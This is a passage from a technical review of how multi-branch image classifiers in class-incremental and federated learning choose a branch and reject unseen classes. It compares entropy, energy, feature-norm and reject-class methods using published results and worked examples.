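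TUNA's final accuracy on ImageNet-A was almost seven points higher than MoTE's, with the same pretrained network and the same division into groups. But TUNA also has the universal adapter and the replayed statistics, so this difference doesn't show that entropy is a better signal than similarity.

High accuracy in such tests may also be weak evidence that the weights help, because much of that accuracy comes from the pretrained network. When Li and colleagues limited the number of adapters, a single adapter trained on the first group handled the later groups of CIFAR-100 and VTAB fairly well. Results initially got worse when they added a few more adapters.

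### Separate heads

BUILD and MORE provide a test closer to the original problem, because each head has outputs for only its own classes. Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods under the protocol described earlier, using the same four scores to choose the head. None of the scores was predictive entropy, but one of them, the largest softmax probability, is closely related to it.

Unlike BUILD, MORE saves some old images (2,000 for CIFAR-100) and gives each head an extra output for images from other groups. When MORE learns a new group, it trains the new head to assign the saved images to this output. It then retrains the older heads, in a step called the "back-update", so that they also reject images from groups learned after their own. Gupta and colleagues tested MORE with and without the back-update.

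With CIFAR-100 in twenty groups, the final accuracies were:

| Score for choosing the head | BUILD | MORE without back-update | MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 59.41% | 64.44% | 68.94% |
| Softmax × Mahalanobis term | 66.86% | 70.15% | 69.94% |
| Energy | 62.90% | 25.11% | 1.59% |
| Energy × Mahalanobis term | 68.98% | 65.91% | 44.45% |

For BUILD, the energy score improved on softmax by 3.5 points, and multiplying it by the Mahalanobis term added another 6.1. With ten groups, accuracy also rose, from 62.90% with softmax to 69.41% with energy and 73.47% with energy times the Mahalanobis term. These results support the general idea of multiplying a confidence score by a measure taken from the features, even when the heads have never trained on one another's classes.

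A feature signal that improves one confidence score may harm another. On CIFAR-10, combining the Mahalanobis term with softmax lowered BUILD's accuracy from 86.63% to 84.64%, but combining it with energy raised accuracy from 88.06% to 89.81%.

The best score for choosing a branch may not be the best one for rejecting unknown classes. On CIFAR-10, BUILD's average AUROC for separating known from unknown classes was 0.921 with softmax and 0.904 with energy and the Mahalanobis term, although softmax was worse for choosing the head. A system could use one score to select a branch and another to decide whether to accept the answer.

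### Why did the energy score fail in MORE?

An accuracy of 1.59% among 100 classes is close to guessing. The same network reached 69.94% with softmax and the Mahalanobis term, so the heads must on average classify at least that share of their own images correctly, and the low accuracy comes from choosing the wrong head.

A difference in scale between heads can't easily explain such a low figure, even though one head may produce higher energies than another for every image. Suppose every head gives higher energies to images of its own classes than to other images, and take the head whose typical energy for its own classes is highest. For images of those classes, each of the other heads produces a lower energy than it typically does for its own classes, which is already lower than this head's. So this head should normally produce the highest energy for images of its own classes, however much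 the scales differ.

The images from at least one group in twenty would then reach the right head, and about 70% of them would get the right class, for an overall accuracy of around 3.5%. Choosing heads at random would also give about 3.5%, but MORE reached only 1.59%, less than half of that. With ten groups, the same calculation gives about 7%, and MORE reached 4.70%. The calculation is approximate because images vary, but the results suggest that many heads produced higher energies for other groups' images than for their own, so the signal was probably reversed and not just badly scaled.

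The extra output could cause such a reversal if the energy score includes it. Suppose branch A has outputs for cat, dog and "other", and its logits for an image of a duck are −1, −2 and 6. Branch B has outputs for duck, frog and "other", and its logits for the same image are 5, 1 and −1.

| Score | Branch A (cat, dog) | Branch B (duck, frog) | Branch chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability, with "other" in the softmax | 0.001 | 0.980 | B |
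| Energy, including "other" | 6.00 | 5.02 | A |
| Energy, excluding "other" | −0.69 | 5.02 | B |

Branch A correctly rejects the duck, but its confident rejection produces a high energy score. Softmax doesn't have this problem, because a high "other" logit takes probability away from cat and dog.

This explanation fits several results. BUILD has no extra output, and its energy score works. The back-update gives the older heads more training in rejection, and it raised MORE's accuracy with softmax from 64.44% to 68.94% while lowering its accuracy with energy from 25.11% to 1.59%. Energy still separated known from unknown classes slightly, with an average AUROC of 0.614, which would be expected if the heads had learned to reject the known classes, which appeared in the saved images, more strongly than classes absent from their training.

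This explanation is still a hypothesis, and scale differences may also have contributed. Subtracting each head's usual energy and dividing by its spread, as *TOOD* does, would correct a difference in scale but not a reversal. Removing the "other" output from the score would correct a reversal if that output caused it. Whatever the cause, the same score can work well or fail completely depending on how the heads were trained.

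### Comparing each group with the others

A system that keeps some old images can also use them to choose a branch. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argued that ordinary OOD detection leaves useful information unused in this setting. A detector for one group measures only how typical the image is of that group, although the system also has examples from the other groups.

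They give an example in which a feature averages 0 both in one group and in all the others, but has a standard deviation of 1 in that group and 0.1 in the others. A value of 0 is the most typical one for the group, yet it is ten times as likely to come from the others. A value of 1 is less typical of the group but almost impossible in the others. A detector that uses only the group's distribution would wrongly rank 0 above 1.

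The best score, by a standard result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is the likelihood ratio. This is the probability density of the image in one group divided by its density in the others. Lin and colleagues proved that this ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC for separating the group from the others. Their method, TPL, can only approximate it, using features from the branch:

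S = log[ exp(β₁ × maximum logit) + exp(β₂ × M + d) ]

Here M is high when the image is close to one of the branch's class averages by Mahalanobis distance, and d is the distance to the nearest saved images from other groups. An image scores well if it is close to the branch's own classes and far from those of other groups. The constants β₁ and β₂ are 1 divided by the average maximum logit and the average M, respectively, on the branch's training images. They scale both quantities to about 1 for a typical image of the branch's own classes, just as dividing a feature norm by its usual value would.

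Suppose a duck's scaled maximum logit is 0.5 in branch A and 1.0 in branch B, and the feature terms are 1.3 and 2.1. The combined scores are 1.67 and 2.39. TPL turns them into weights using softmax with a temperature of 0.05, which makes branch B's weight more than a million times branch A's. In practice, TPL usually chooses a single branch.

Lin and colleagues tested TPL on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, divided in five different ways, with five random class orders for each. TPL's final accuracy averaged 76.2%, compared with 71.6% for MORE and 73.7% for ROW, a related method that also stores old images. Training on all the classes together, which gives an approximate upper limit, reached 81.3%. On CIFAR-100 in twenty groups, TPL reached 76.3%, about seven points more than BUILD's best score with the same type of pretrained network. BUILD stores no images, so part of that difference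 comes from TPL having examples from the other groups. Halving the number of saved images lowered TPL's average accuracy by only 0.65 points.

Its ablation says more about the signals:

| Method for choosing the branch | Average final accuracy |
|---|---|
| The underlying network, HAT, without TPL's scores | 63.41% |
| Maximum logit | 68.69% |
| Likelihood ratio | 71.25% |
| Likelihood ratio and largest softmax probability | 71.32% |
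| Likelihood ratio and energy | 75.76% |
| Likelihood ratio and maximum logit | 76.21% |

Adding the largest softmax probability to the likelihood ratio barely helped, while adding the maximum logit gained five points. The gain came from the level of the logits, which softmax discards. Entropy also depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it would probably add little in this system, although Lin and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

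Energy also worked well here, even though TPL trains its heads with an extra class for images from other groups, much as MORE does without the back-update. TPL leaves that class out when it makes predictions and divides its scores by their usual values. Either difference could explain why energy worked in TPL, so the result doesn't show what went wrong in MORE, but it suggests that training with an extra class doesn't always make the energy score fail.

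Lin and colleagues say that earlier methods that chose the group by entropy, including HyperNet and PR-Ent, performed poorly because their designers did not treat the choice as an OOD detection problem. TUNA gets good results with entropy, but other differences between the systems probably matter more, since TUNA starts from a strong pretrained network and computes entropy over a shared class list.

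Lin and colleagues also tried 20 OOD detectors on the same kind of network and found a linear relationship between the detectors' AUROC and final accuracy. With the same branches, a better detector generally leads to better branch choices, but even a good detector can lead to bad choices if the branches' scores aren't comparable.

### Models from separate data owners

In one-shot federated learning, each data owner trains a model and communicates with the server only once. *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (Amato, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to combine the models' logits, which are to weight the owners equally or by how much data they hold. Neither weight depends on the image being classified, so an owner with many cat images would have as much influence when the image shows a duck as when it shows a cat.

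In *Towards a Larger Model via One-Shot Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Client Models*, Ye, An and colleagues (2025) introduced FedOL, which weights the owners' predictions by their entropy on each image in a public, unlabelled collection. It uses the exp(−H) rule from earlier with a temperature of 1. A larger model on the server is then trained to imitate the owners' predictions, with more weight on those with low entropy. FedOL uses the weights only for this training, not to vote on new images.

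The server also uses entropy to choose which predictions become provisional labels for the public images. In the first round of server training, FedOL accepts only the 10% of each model's predictions with the lowest entropy. It raises this share by five percentage points in each later round, and the vote includes the server's own model from the second round. Because the limit applies to each model separately, a model can't supply most of the labels just by having low entropy on every image.

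In the tests, ten owners trained small networks on CIFAR-100 and shared predictions for 5,000 public images. All methods were limited to one round of communication. FedOL reached 35.8% accuracy when each owner held 30 classes and 33.5% when each held 20. It beat the best competing method by more than 5.8% in every division of the data. One competitor, MinE, picks the prediction with the lowest entropy.

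FedOL's success isn't good evidence for the weights themselves, because no ablation replaced them with equal weights. The provisional labels, repeated training and larger server model could account for much of the gain. The weights may also be quite weak. With ten owners holding 20 classes each, two owners hold any given class on average. If those two have an entropy of 0.5 and the other eight have 1.0, the two together get only 29% of the weight. A temperature of 0.1 would raise their share to 97%.

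Results reported for FedCC, a later method that exchanges predictions over several rounds, suggest that confidence weights are likely to fail when each owner has data from only one class. Ye and colleagues tested FedHKT, whose confidence-based weights FedOL used as a model for its own, and FedDF, which averages the owners' predictions equally. On a very uneven division of Tiny ImageNet, FedHKT reached 21.3% and FedDF 16.9%. But when each owner held one CIFAR-10 class, FedHKT got 11.1% and FedDF 11.7%. If all ten models always answer with their only class and are equally certain, entropy gives them equal weights.

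FedCC, which did far better in that test, uses entropy at an earlier stage. When an owner's model has high entropy for a public image, FedCC trains the model to give more probability to its "unknown" output. The server then weights each prediction by the probability that the model did not assign to "unknown". Because the weight comes from this trained output, a confident model can still have little influence.

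### Is there any evidence for feature norm as a weight?

None of these experiments weights branches by feature norm, either alone or multiplied by entropy. The evidence for combining the two signals is therefore limited, and comes mainly from results from using each signal as a detector and from experiments with related scores.

The maximum logit is the closest of these scores to the feature norm, because it increases with the norm. TPL's five-point gain from adding it suggests that the norm may be useful once the system divides it by its usual value for that branch. But the maximum logit also depends on the direction of the features, so the gain can't be credited to the norm alone.

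BUILD's Mahalanobis term multiplies a confidence score by a measure taken from the features, but it may not support weighting branches by feature norm. Müller and Hein found that in some vision transformers, images with short feature vectors have small Mahalanobis distances. In those models, the Mahalanobis term would favour a branch where the image's feature vector is short, whereas a norm weight would favour one where it is long.

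MoTE may unintentionally weight adapters by feature norm. It ignores the norm when it compares an image with the class prototypes, but its formula for combining adapters sums their feature vectors without normalizing them first. An adapter that produces longer vectors would therefore influence the result more than its assigned weight alone would allow. Li and colleagues did not test whether this helps or harms.

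There is also reason to expect the norm to work poorly in the class-incremental methods described here, from TUNA to TPL, because they all use vision transformers, in which unfamiliar photographs sometimes have larger norms than familiar ones. The federated experiments used small ResNets, in which unfamiliar images more often have smaller norms. An owner in that setting could send the norm as one extra number with each prediction. This would probably not help if each owner had only one class, because ordinary training on a single class leaves the norm uninformative.

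## Can a branch be trained to recognise classes that are not its own?

Entropy and feature norm are by-products of training a branch on its own classes. A designer can instead train the branch to reject other classes, as MORE, TPL and FedCC do with an extra output. In one direct comparison, such an output chose the right branch for 73% of images, compared with 57% for entropy. But most of these methods need examples of classes to reject, and whoever trains the branch may not have any.

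### The reject class

Researchers often call the extra output a reject class. Branch A then has three outputs, for cat, dog and "other", and softmax divides the probability among them. Training still uses cross-entropy but adds negative examples, which are images from outside the branch's classes, labelled "other". Suppose A gives a training picture of a duck 70% for cat, 10% for dog and 20% for "other". The loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and training lowers it by moving probability from cat and dog to "other".

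Negative examples can far outnumber a branch's own images. In the uneven version of ImageNet that Sharma and colleagues divided among three experts, the 136 rarest classes have 1,643 training images and the other 864 classes have 114,203. The expert for the rarest classes could get 98.6% of all these training images right by always answering "other".

To prevent this, Sharma and colleagues train each expert on only a fraction of its negative examples, chosen with a validation set. This makes "other" rarer in training than in the full data, so they add the logarithm of the undersampling ratio to the "other" logit. If training keeps one negative example in 20, the correction is log 20, or about 3.0. Suppose an image has a logit of 3 for one of the expert's own classes and 1 for "other", and the remaining classes have negligible probability. The correction raises the probability of "other" from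 12% to 73%.

This restores the proportions of the training set, which may differ from those in use. The test set has the same number of images for each class, so the rarest classes make up 13.6% of its images, compared with 1.4% in training. A correction based on the training proportions would therefore make this expert reject too many images. Sharma and colleagues also rescale and shift the experts' logits using validation images balanced like the test set, which can compensate for this.

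The branches are combined by dividing each one's "other" probability equally among the classes it lacks, then averaging the results. Suppose that, for an image of a duck, branch A gives 0.1 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.8 for "other". Dividing the 0.8 gives 0.4 each for duck and frog. If branch B gives 0.7 for duck, 0.1 for frog and 0.2 for "other", the average is 0.55 for duck, 0.25 for frog and 0.1 each for cat and dog. Branch A's "other" probability adds equally to both of branch B's classes.

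The accuracy on each group of classes was:

| System | Common classes | Middle classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all classes | 54.3% | 26.2% | 5.7% |
| Experts, averaged | 26.3% | 21.3% | 38.9% |
| Experts, rescaled and then averaged | 43.2% | 34.3% | 18.9% |
| Experts, with the right one always chosen | 54.2% | 43.3% | 45.7% |

The rescaled experts reached 35.7% overall, only slightly more than the single network's 34.4%. Always choosing the right expert would have given 47.9%. So even experts trained to reject one another's classes often competed for the same image, which Sharma and colleagues call "expert collision". They point out that a reject class is hard to learn because its images vary so much. The rare-class expert's single reject output has to cover 864 classes.

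### Learning from the other branches' data

*Split-Ensemble* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also trains every branch on the whole dataset, but changes the target for negative examples. In a system with N classes, a branch with K of them should give a negative example a probability of 1/N for each of its own classes and (N − K)/N for "other". For a duck, branch A's target is therefore 25% cat, 25% dog and 50% "other". Each class gets 1/N whichever branch it belongs to, which should reduce the advantage that branches with fewer classes have when branches compete.

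They keep all the negative examples but give them less weight in the loss. The weight for a class with n training images is

w = (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ), with β = 0.9999

If the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 are split into five groups of 20, each branch's "other" class has 80 times as many images as any one of the branch's own classes. The formula makes the weight of each "other" image about 20 times smaller.

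Chen and colleagues compared their target with a plain reject label, using CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones. With two branches, their target raised accuracy from 71.0% to 77.7% and AUROC from 0.760 to 0.781. With four or five branches, accuracy rose by less than one point and AUROC by less than 0.01.

They also tested whether it matters which classes share a branch. Grouping similar classes gave better detection than grouping them at random:

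| Branches | AUROC, random groups | AUROC, similar classes together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.789 | 0.796 |
| 4 | 0.775 | 0.791 |
| 5 | 0.773 | 0.789 |

A likely reason is that random grouping may put cats in one branch and dogs in another, so each branch has to reject lookalikes. If cats and dogs share a branch, the images in "other" look less like that branch's own classes. The branch must still tell cats from dogs, but it has labelled examples of both.

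Grouping classes has a modest effect compared with other design choices. The branches in Split-Ensemble share their early layers, and changing the rule for where they separate moved AUROC between 0.767 and 0.799. Also, only a designer who holds all the data can choose the groups. In class-incremental learning, the order in which classes arrive determines the groups, and in federated learning, who owns the data determines them.

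### Learning from stored examples

A class-incremental system can keep a few old images as negative examples. *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* does this with up to 2,000 images from CIFAR-100, or 20 per class. Every group of classes uses the same frozen image filters but has its own batch normalization settings, about 15,000 numbers in all, and its own head with an "unknown" output. The loss for a new head is

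L = −(average of log p(correct class) over new images) − (average of log p("unknown") over stored images)

Taking the two averages separately gives both sets of images equal weight, however many there are of each. To classify an image, the system picks the head that gives "unknown" the lowest probability.

No older images exist when the first head trains, so without correction its "unknown" probability stayed at zero and it always looked like the best match. With ten groups, the system chose the right group for only 10% of images. An alignment stage similar to MORE's back-update fixes this by retraining all the heads on the same balanced set of stored images after each new group.

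With alignment, the "unknown" output chose the right head much more often than signals read from ordinary heads:

| Score for choosing the head | Right head chosen | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 57.15% | 56.89% |
| Entropy | 57.49% | 57.24% |
| Energy | 60.82% | 60.07% |
| Maximum logit | 60.83% | 60.11% |
| "Unknown" output | 72.77% | 69.59% |

This is strong evidence that training a branch to reject classes that are not its own can work better than using its entropy. But the heads used for the other four scores had neither an "unknown" output nor the alignment stage, so the 15-point lead over entropy includes the benefit of training on stored images as well as that of the extra output.

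The "unknown" output is better for comparing heads than for making a decision with a fixed cutoff. Its average probability was 0.95 to 0.96 for images from other groups, but 0.31 to 0.46 for a head's own images. A cutoff of 0.5 would probably reject many images from the head's own classes.

### Making negative examples

If a branch has no access to images of other classes, it can train on artificial ones. Mohamad, Neubert and Argayo (2022), in *FedOS*, trained an image generator on half of Tiny ImageNet and sent it to every owner in a federated system. Each owner generates images with it, labels them "unknown" and adds them to its training data. The loss is

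L = L(own images) + W × L(generated images)

where W sets how much the generated images count.

The test used CIFAR-10, 20 owners and a small network. In the most uneven division, where many owners had only one class, FedOS scored 69.1% after 500 rounds, compared with 60.8% for ordinary averaging of the owners' models. These scores are relative, apparently to a model trained on all the data in one place. FedIR, which instead gives more weight to classes that an owner has few examples of, reached 69.0%.

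FedOS switches off the "unknown" output before classifying test images, so the output never rejects an image or affects a vote. The experiment therefore shows only that training with artificial unknowns can improve a merged model. Merging also creates a conflict when one owner's model learns to reject ducks and another learns to recognize them. According to *FedPD* (2023), averaging such models can make the weights for rejecting unknowns and those for known classes interfere with each other.

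FedOV, a voting method that Diao and colleagues proposed, uses each model's "unknown" output in the final decision. Each data owner makes negative examples by altering its own images until they no longer look like their original class, then changes some of them further to make them harder for the model to reject. The trained models vote with the probabilities they assign to real classes, so a model that assigns most of its probability to "unknown" has little influence on the vote.

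In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly chose cat over duck because branch A gave cat 98% and branch B gave duck 90%. Suppose A now gives "unknown" 85% and B gives it 5%, and each divides the remaining probability among its own classes in the same proportions as before. Cat then scores 0.15 × 0.98 = 0.15 and duck scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86, so the classifier correctly chooses duck.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FedLPA*, tested FedOV on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with ten owners who each had two of the ten digits. They varied the number of epochs, or passes through each owner's training data:

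| Epochs of local training | FedOV accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 71.00% |
| 20 | 70.27% |
| 50 | 69.23% |
| 100 | 65.83% |
| 200 | 64.50% |

After 200 epochs, Liu and colleagues' own method, which merges the models into one, reached 69.63%, and simple averaging of the models' weights reached 16.47%. Longer training made FedOV worse, but it was still far better than simple averaging.

One hypothesis is that the models gradually learn to detect the alterations themselves, such as unnatural edges, and become less likely to reject real digits from other owners. Another is that their logits keep growing, as in the networks LogitNorm was designed to correct, so that wrong votes become more confident. Measuring the "unknown" probability for other owners' digits after each training length would help test both hypotheses.

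### Separate yes-or-no outputs

Softmax needs a reject class because its probabilities must sum to 1. A one-vs-all classifier avoids this by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each class. It turns the logit z for a class into a probability by itself:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If branch A's logits for a duck are −3 for cat and −2.5 for dog, softmax turns them into 38% and 62%. Applying a sigmoid to each logit separately gives 5% and 8%, so the branch can reject both classes without an extra output. This works only if the logits are low for ducks. Branch A can use dogs as negative examples for "cat" and cats for "dog", but it has no ducks to train on.

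Park, Yeo and Lee (2025), in *OvA-LP*, used separate outputs to make federated training more stable. In ordinary training with softmax, the update to one class's weights depends on the logits of every other class. For an image with feature vector h, the update for class c is proportional to

(1 − p_c) h if the image belongs to class c, and −p_c h if it doesn't

where p_c is the softmax probability. Separate outputs replace p_c with q_c, which depends only on that class's own logit. An owner with many cats and no ducks then no longer has its cat logits influencing the updates for duck.

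They divided CIFAR-100 among 100 owners and trained only the final layer on top of a frozen vision transformer. The server averaged the owners' final layers after each round. Accuracy on uneven data is the average over three divisions, including one in which each owner had a single class:

| Final layer | Evenly divided data | Unevenly divided data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.13% | 53.70% |
| Separate outputs | 90.03% | 85.89% |
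| Separate outputs, trained in two stages | 90.04% | 86.34% |

The feature network was the same in all three cases, so the 32-point gain came from the change of output. The two-stage version uses only positive examples in the first round, which pulls each class's weights towards the average features of its images. It then adds negative examples. Two-stage training made little difference to final accuracy but reduced the rounds needed to get close to it from 15 to 1.

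OvA-LP starts from a strong pretrained network and, in the main tests, requires all 100 owners to take part in every round. It also merges the owners' work into one classifier, and the test contained no unknown classes. The results therefore show that separate outputs can prevent harm from missing classes during training, but not that they can reject an unknown class such as a horse. *FedOpenMatch* applies one-vs-all outputs to a problem closer to rejecting unknown classes, in which the owners' unlabelled images include categories missing from their labelled ones.

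### An extra output without negative examples

Taha, Montavon and Körber (2025), in *Drainage*, add an output that needs no images labelled "unknown". It takes probability from training images whose labels the network can't easily explain, for example because someone mislabelled them. Let p_t be the probability of the labelled class, p_d that of the drainage output and p_J the total for all other classes. The loss is

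L = log[ 1 + α (p_d + p_J) / p_t + β p_J / p_d ]

where α and β are positive constants. The last term makes it better to put probability on drainage than on a wrong class.

Suppose both constants are 1 and the network assigns an image probabilities of 0.2 for the labelled class, 0.1 for drainage and 0.7 in total for the other classes. The loss is log 12, or 2.48. Moving 0.6 from the other classes to drainage lowers the loss to 1.64, while moving the same amount to the labelled class lowers it to 0.81. Predicting the label correctly therefore reduces the loss most, but the network can also reduce it by using drainage when the label doesn't fit. Ordinary cross-entropy would stay at 1.61 after the move to drainage, because it depends only on the labelled class's probability.

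This raised accuracy by up to 9% over existing methods on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with many wrong labels. In a smaller demonstration, Taha and colleagues gave all training images of the digits 7, 8 and 9 random labels from 0 to 6. The network then assigned test images of those three digits to drainage.

The network was trained on these digits many times with contradictory labels, so it was not detecting unseen classes. Branch A is trained on correctly labelled cats and dogs, and on no ducks. The loss does not directly train it to send ducks to drainage, though the branch may do so if ducks resemble the training images that are hard for it to classify.

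### Access, privacy and training time

The best negative examples are real images from the other branches, but data owners in federated learning often can't share them. Storing a few may not be acceptable either, especially in medicine. With skin-lesion photographs in eight classes, the method with task-specific batch normalization reached 49.9% when it stored five images per class and 44.8% when it stored two. Storing two per class still means keeping 16 patients' pictures after training.

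Using artificial examples avoids sharing images, but some privacy concerns remain. Liu and colleagues object that FedOV requires owners to know which classes they lack, which they consider a risk to private label information. The trained model could also reveal missing classes. If a hospital's model classifies every picture of a certain disease as "unknown", others may infer that the hospital had no such cases in its training data.

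Retraining old branches takes time too. When CIFAR-100 was split into ten groups, learning the last group took 55 minutes, half of it spent on alignment. With fifty groups, it took 111 minutes, 96 of them on alignment. Entropy and feature norm require no such retraining, though putting them on a common scale may need a few images from each branch.

### Does rejection carry over to unknown classes?

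A branch that has learned to reject some classes may still accept others. Suppose branch A classifies cats and dogs, with ducks and frogs as negative examples, and branch B does the reverse. A horse may look enough like a dog for B to reject it and A to accept it, since A has only learned to separate cats and dogs from ducks and frogs. The system then labels the horse a dog, even though both branches have a reject class.

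Split-Ensemble provides some evidence on how often rejection carries over, because Chen and colleagues tested it on images from outside every branch's classes. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, they compared it with a single network scored by its largest softmax probability:

| Unknown images | Single network: AUROC | Split-Ensemble: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.805 | 0.792 |
| House numbers | 0.877 | 0.812 |
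| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 0.858 | 0.884 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 0.844 | 0.827 |
| Scenes, cropped | 0.767 | 0.853 |
| Scenes, resized | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| Uniform noise | 0.592 | 0.883 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.406 | 0.631 |

The average over all eight datasets rose from 0.750 to 0.814, but the whole improvement came from the two kinds of noise. Over the six collections of photographs, the average went from 0.834 to 0.833. Training on other branches' classes therefore gave no general advantage on real images here.

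The results were better with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. Split-Ensemble's AUROC was higher for all six collections of photographs, and the average rose from 0.904 to 0.935. For CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC rose from 0.874 to 0.896. The tests of the method with task-specific batch normalization provide no comparable evidence, because every class in them belonged to one of the heads.

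## Which unseen classes escape both signals?

An unseen class can give a branch low entropy and a normal feature norm, even when every branch's scores are on a common scale. Branch weights and a threshold cannot then detect the class, because both depend on at least one signal being abnormal.

### Two kinds of sparrow

Suppose branch C is trained to tell house sparrows from robins, and branch D to tell tree sparrows from crows. A red breast is enough to tell a robin from a house sparrow, so training does little to make branch C detect crown colour. But crown colour is one of the main differences between the two sparrows. The crown is grey in a male house sparrow and chestnut in a tree sparrow.

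In this invented example, branch C detects only three features: a streaked brown back, a pale breast and a red breast. Its final layer gives them weights of 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25 for house sparrow, and the opposite weights for robin.

| Photograph shown to branch C | Features | Logits | Probability of house sparrow | Entropy | Feature norm (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sparrow | 6.0, 4.0, 0 | 2.50, −2.50 | 0.993 | 0.040 | 7.21 |
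| Tree sparrow | 5.8, 4.0, 0 | 2.45, −2.45 | 0.993 | 0.044 | 7.05 |

The tree sparrow's norm is 98% of the house sparrow's, so dividing by the usual norm doesn't help. Suppose branch D gives tree sparrow 95% and has its usual norm. Multiplying exp(−H) by the relative norm gives 0.94 for branch C and 0.82 for branch D, which normalize to weights of 0.53 and 0.47. The system then predicts "house sparrow" with a score of 0.53, against 0.44 for tree sparrow. A third kind of sparrow, which no branch has learned, could pass a threshold just as easily.

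The same thing happens in real networks. Li and colleagues, who argued that entropy measures the wrong kind of uncertainty, trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy on those classes, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much this overlap matters in larger networks. For each of four ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of unfamiliar ones. They call this classifier an oracle because, unlike an ordinary detector, it learns from examples of both. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder collections of unfamiliar photographs. They call the remaining error irreducible, but that is a little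 too strong, because a nonlinear classifier or features from earlier layers might do better. Still, a score computed from the same features without any unfamiliar examples is unlikely to beat the oracle by much.

### An unfamiliar object beside a familiar one

In a photograph of a cat beside a horse, Branch A (cat, dog) detects the usual cat features and has no "horse" output to compete with "cat". If its logits are 5 for cat and 0 for dog, the entropy is only 0.04. A photograph of a cat beside a dog might give both classes a logit of 5, which makes the entropy 0.69. Entropy would therefore flag the photograph of two known animals and accept the one that contains an unknown animal.

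The feature norm may hardly change either. Many networks average each feature over all positions in the image before the final layer. If the familiar features are spread evenly over 49 positions and an unfamiliar object then covers five of them, the norm falls by only about a tenth, even when no feature responds to the object. It falls less if the object activates some of the branch's features.

Whether this is an error depends on the task. "Cat" is a correct answer if the question is whether the photograph contains a cat. But answering "mole" could be dangerous if a photograph shows an ordinary mole beside an unfamiliar kind of lesion. One remedy is to locate each object first and score it separately, but the program that locates objects must then find kinds of object that it never saw in training.

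### Training that packs classes tightly

Training a network to separate known classes may also remove differences that would help it detect new ones. The CenterLoss penalty, for example, pulls each image's feature vector towards the average for its class. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested its effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

The unfamiliar images were house numbers, random noise, and images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no close counterpart in CIFAR-10. A small network combined the Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the nearest class average and predictive entropy into one score. Ray trained this network on CIFAR-10 images, noise and a separate set of house numbers. The distance and similarity measures used features scaled to a length of 1, so the score did not use the feature norm directly.

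| Training | Accuracy | House numbers: AUROC | CIFAR-100 classes: AUROC | Noise: AUROC | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CenterLoss | 93.40% | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
| Without CenterLoss | 93.11% | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

CenterLoss made the classes about three times as compact by Ray's measure and slightly improved accuracy, but detection got worse. However, the table compares single training runs. Over five runs with CenterLoss, the average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The run without CenterLoss had a higher average AUROC than all five, which is some evidence that CenterLoss hurts detection, but the gap of 0.012 is not much larger than the variation between runs.

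Ray suggests that tight clusters leave less room to separate unfamiliar images, or that they distort the estimate of the features' spread used to compute the Mahalanobis distance. The experiment didn't test either explanation, and it doesn't show that the network had discarded particular features.

Another of Ray's comparisons is relevant to classes from the same dataset. Adding features from an earlier layer raised AUROC from 0.899 to 0.916 on house numbers, which differ in style from the training images. It barely changed AUROC on the CIFAR-100 classes (0.897 and 0.896), which are new kinds of object in a similar style.

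Ray also tested a mixture of five experts, each a small classifier on a shared ResNet-18, with a learned gate that weighted each expert's logits. The mixture classified 88.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, slightly more than a plain network (87.1%), but was much worse at detecting unfamiliar images, with an average AUROC of 0.705 compared with 0.867.

The plain network used its largest softmax probability as its score, while the mixture used its largest gate weight. Like branch weights, gate weights always sum to 1, so they can't show that no expert has learned an input's class. All five experts also trained on the same ten classes. The result therefore doesn't show how well entropy or feature norm would have worked in the mixture.

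### Deliberately altered images

Someone can also alter an image of an unseen class so that it escapes both signals. Small changes to many pixels, which a person may not notice, can raise the logit of one class and so lower the branch's entropy. The same changes can increase the feature norm, because the logit depends partly on it.

This weakness would follow from the familiarity hypothesis. If a detector responds to missing familiar features, an attacker only has to add some to fool it, without removing the unfamiliar object. Combining entropy and norm may make an attack harder, but an attacker who knows about both signals can try to change them together. Good results on ordinary photographs are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on deliberately altered ones.

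### Do the two signals fail together?

Combining two signals helps most when they miss different images. Suppose entropy and feature norm each miss 30% of unknown images, and the system accepts an image only if both look normal. If the misses are independent, the system accepts 9% of unknown images. If they always coincide, it accepts 30%. For a correlation of r between the misses, the share is

0.09 + 0.21r

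This is 15% when r is 0.3 and 25% when r is 0.75.

Predictive entropy and feature norm are likely to be somewhat correlated. A theorem by Park and colleagues shows that the L1 norm of the features approaches the confidence of a hidden classifier. That classifier uses the same activations as the ordinary one, so an image that closely resembles a known class can mislead both. The two signals can still conflict, for example when a feature vector has a large norm but points between two classes, which gives high entropy.

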